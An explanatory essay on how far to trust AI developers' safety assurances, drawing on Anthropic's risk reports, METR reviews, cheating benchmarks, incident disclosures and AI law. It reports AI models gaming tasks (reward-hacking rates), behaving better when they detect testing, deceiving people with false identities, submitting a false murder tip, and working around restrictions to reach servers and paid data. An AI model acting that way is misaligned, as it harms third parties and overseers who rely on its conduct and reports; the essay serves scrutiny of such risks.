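In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. It could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help to someone making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established this. So it tightened security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and added filters for weapons-related requests. The Independent Panel thought WHO could have taken the same kind of precaution over human-to-human transmission in January 2020.

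The Next Web reports that, from the first day until April 2026, the filters did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The same fault stopped the company from logging suspicious exchanges.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had another Claude model search the affected conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety testing, and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody did anything terrible, but its strength depends on how many harmful conversations the model missed. The random sample was also small. If 5 percent of the safety-testing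 transcripts had been real misuse, a sample of 30 would still have contained none about a fifth of the time.

The gap weakened the company's earlier assurance more, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, had not considered the feedback platforms. In August the company revised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to low. It added that finding one such gap made it more likely that there were others it didn't know about.

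Anthropic also raised its current rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It made the change although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff disagreed about it, according to The Next Web.

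These admissions are more informative than another reassurance would have been. The CDC rated the risk to the public "low" in eight outbreaks in a row, whereas Anthropic changed its rating within six months and corrected an old one. But anyone who relied on the "very low" rating in February, before the correction, had no way of knowing about the gap.

### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's assurances. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Anthropic has also shown it unpublished material.

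METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence clear but said that some conclusions might be overconfident. METR (March 2026) later agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought the model might have behaved better because it could tell it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, so the assessment could have missed more.

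METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That record is reasonable evidence against frequent and conspicuous harm, but weaker evidence against harm that nobody is looking for. The gap in the weapons filters was still open in March, ten months after it began, and Anthropic had missed it in its February report.

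The next review, METR (2026), was harsher. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development, citing a survey of how people used the model as part of the evidence. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had not accounted for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

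METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the published evidence alone. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic's claim was probably true, but it was over-reassuring in the same way as Christine Todd Whitman's statement about New York's air, because Anthropic hadn't collected the evidence to support it.

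By November METR's researchers had done a deeper review, spending about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

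In August, Anthropic had reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR compared the public and private versions of that report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. (How fast models improve and how fast research goes are different measures, so 1.9 doesn't by itself contradict "not yet twice".)

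Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. Readers can't check this, since Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but a company could give both reasons for hiding almost anything about its progress.

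### Other critics and testers

Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the August report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the draft as candid and largely faithful, but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. Because Anthropic trained the reviewer, the criticisms deserve more weight than the praise, which is worth little as evidence.

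The blogger thezvi objects to the structure of the August safety case. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, from weakening safety research to copying itself out of the company's control, and argues that each is unlikely or that the company would catch it. The argument works only if the list covers nearly everything, because planning for eight known dangers doesn't show how the company would cope with one it hadn't listed. thezvi still accepts an overall rating of "low", mainly because the uncertainty is too great for "very low".

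Government testers have found behaviour that developers' own tests had not brought to public attention. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic and OpenAI models with some safeguards lowered. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that Anthropic's most advanced model used false identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. Ordinary customers might never see this behaviour with the safeguards fully in place, but the result is still relevant to claims about what the model can do.

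Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their practices and leaves the testing of models to others. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in development, so it has a point of view. Its independent reviewers gave these grades in July:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
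|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The leading companies did better at sharing information than at assessing risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause development under some conditions, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Dropping such a promise makes safety tests less reassuring, because a bad result no longer commits the company to stop.

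Gray Swan, a security startup, runs a public tracker of model behavior. In its 25-scenario test of reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

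Even the lowest rate isn't negligible for software that works all day. Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero because agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) have many chances to cheat in ordinary work (quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). If an agent had 100 such chances in a day and cheated at a rate of 0.8 percent, it would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once.

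Cheating rates were much higher on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In October the center put Claude Opus 5.5 at 11 percent, compared with 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's test. The next lowest rate was 39 percent, for Muse Spark 1.3, and Grok's was 78 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. So any OpenAI model on that list cheated at least 39 percent of the time, although OpenAI's models did best on Gray Swan's test. The two tests may have used different versions of the models, and they tempt models to cheat in different ways. Because cheating rates depend on the setting, a developer could truthfully quote whichever test gave its model the lower rate.

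Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. But it sells AI security, and it developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Outside testers have interests too, though usually smaller ones than the developer's.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented account of seeing someone who matched a description near a murder scene, using a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, the Associated Press reported (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

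Anthropic discovered on 28 September that its AI model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was closer to twelve weeks, and for the first ten Anthropic did not know what its model had done. No detective spent time on the tip because it had gone into the website's spam, not because of any Anthropic safeguard.

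Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, along with several others. In one, a more capable model hit an error while using a university's scientific tool, found a weakness in the tool, and used it to run commands on the university's server. In others, models submitted forms on live websites despite instructions not to, or got around restrictions to retrieve information that normally costs money. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task.

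The false tip was partly a failure of instructions. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. A person given the same instructions would have known not to invent evidence about a murder.

The October report was the third in a series. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. This led Anthropic to check its own records, and nine days later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In three tests, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In its first account, Anthropic stressed a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the test environment. It wrote to Congress that the incidents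 were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it later walked back this statement.

In September Anthropic gave a different explanation. It had found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. The company called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and to staff, who were allowed to share confidential information.

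Between the first and later disclosures, Anthropic also gave an assurance about its sandbox, the sealed-off software environment in which it runs tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a search of recent tests run inside the sandbox found no examples of a model "breaking the sandbox boundary" to reach forbidden resources. Nothing in the later disclosures contradicts this, but the search covered only tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools. The July incidents had involved a partner's environment, and many of the October ones took place on the open web. The assurance was a narrow evidence claim, like Jay Bhattacharya's announcement that the United States had no cases of Andes virus.

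Anthropic said that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact", and the evidence so far supports that as a description of the harm already done. For predicting future harm, it is more useful to know that the models misbehaved in several different settings and that the company usually found out weeks later, after it had started looking.

### How developers differ from health officials

A developer has a much larger stake in its assurance than a health agency usually does. The CDC didn't make Andes virus and earns nothing from it, whereas Anthropic makes and sells Claude and, according to KSL, was preparing in November to list its shares in what could be the largest stock-market flotation ever. Britain's agriculture ministry during the BSE crisis is a closer comparison than the CDC, and Boeing with the 737 MAX is the closest of the three.

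The developer also holds most of the data. Doctors in Beijing could count their own SARS patients and tell a journalist that the official figure was false. Outsiders can test an AI model after its release, but they can't see unreleased ones. METR found that Anthropic had built at least three unreleased models over six months, known publicly as Models 2, 3 and 4.

There is also no equivalent of WHO's 3,031 outbreak reports for calculating a base rate. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, but the industry has produced only a few generations of highly capable models, and each could do things the previous one couldn't. A run of safe releases therefore justifies little more confidence than the contained outbreaks of SARS and MERS did before COVID-19.

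An assurance about a model also goes out of date quickly, because developers are spending billions of dollars to make their models more capable. The August report covered the period to 15 July. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. By November, the company had two newer models that the report had not assessed.

Developers have a large advantage because they can examine the hazard before anyone else is exposed to it. Epidemiologists had to estimate R for Andes virus from a few dozen patients, whereas a developer can run the same model through thousands of tests, change one condition at a time, and delay the release if the results are worrying. This advantage shrinks if models can detect when they are being tested. It shrinks further once staff start using a model internally, because several of the catastrophes on Anthropic's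 list could begin inside the company.

Some developers also publish results that make their products look bad. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some tests of computer use, including knowingly giving small amounts of help with chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). It would be hard to find a health agency that volunteers evidence of its own failures as often. Such disclosures should make people trust the company's honesty more and consider its models less safe.

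AI executives also warn about their own technology more forcefully than health officials usually warn about a disease. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Critics think such warnings serve the companies, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, listed reasons to doubt Anthropic's sincerity, including a draft bill it shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

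Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money. The company had its most capable class of models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Its weapons filters block so many harmless questions that competitors advertise looser filters. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese state control. Economists would take such acts more seriously than the warnings because they involve giving up revenue. thezvi agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks that other considerations forced the decision in several cases.

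The delay from February to June is good evidence that Anthropic believed its own warning about hacking, but it doesn't show that the safeguards the company eventually added were good enough. Similarly, John Gummer's offer of a beefburger to his daughter during the BSE crisis was evidence that he believed British beef was safe, but it didn't show that he was right.

### What the law requires

California has the most detailed American law on these claims, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and say how much outside evaluators were involved. For models they use internally, they must send the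 state regular summaries of the risks.

The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition covers events such as deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, so Anthropic almost certainly had no duty under the act to report the false police tip. The act also does not require outside review, and a company can comply by stating that there was none.

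The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator more power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

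The AI Act doesn't require an independent evaluation before release. Companies that signed a voluntary code of practice have committed to using outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Under the code, companies send their full safety reports to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. European regulators may therefore learn more than Californians do, while ordinary readers may still be unable to tell whether an assurance is sound.

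The US government has mostly relied on companies to police themselves. The Pulse of NH reported that technology leaders, including Amodei, signed a self-policing agreement in September 2026 at a meeting with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so for the August report.

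### Scoring one claim

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". This is a good claim to score because the company published its reasoning and several critics have examined it. The judgments in the last column are rough, and the factors overlap.

| Factor | Evidence | Effect on the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the hazard | Many tests, but models may recognise them | Raises it somewhat |
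| Quality of the search for bad news | Automated monitoring and transcript reviews; three break-ins came to light only in a later review | Lowers it |
| Feedback on similar judgments | A short series of reports; Anthropic has already corrected the February one | Gives little support |
| Independence | The developer assessed its own product; its trust requested no outside review | Lowers it |
| Openness to revision | The report has a cut-off date, and the rating has moved before | Raises it |
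| Actions that match the words | No plans to release Model 2, but staff use it internally | Little effect |

The ratio then depends on whether Anthropic would have published "low" even if its models had been dangerous. It probably would not have if its tests had revealed the danger. If the tests had missed it, the company would have written almost exactly the same report in good faith.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic would publish a risk rating of "low" or better 95 percent of the time if its models were safe. If they were dangerous, it would publish one 20 percent of the time when its tests caught the danger and 95 percent of the time when they missed it. Suppose also that a reader starts out 90 percent sure that the models are safe.

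| Share of dangers the tests would catch | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief after the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 91% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 94% |
| 90% | 3.5 | 97% |

The result depends mostly on how sensitive the tests are, which was also METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March. The middle row seems the most reasonable guess, given what the company's checks missed this year, though nobody outside the company can show that it is more accurate than 30 or 70 percent. Developers can measure part of this sensitivity by training a hidden flaw into a model and counting how many teams of auditors find it, but that would only show how well auditors catch flaws that somebody thought to plant.
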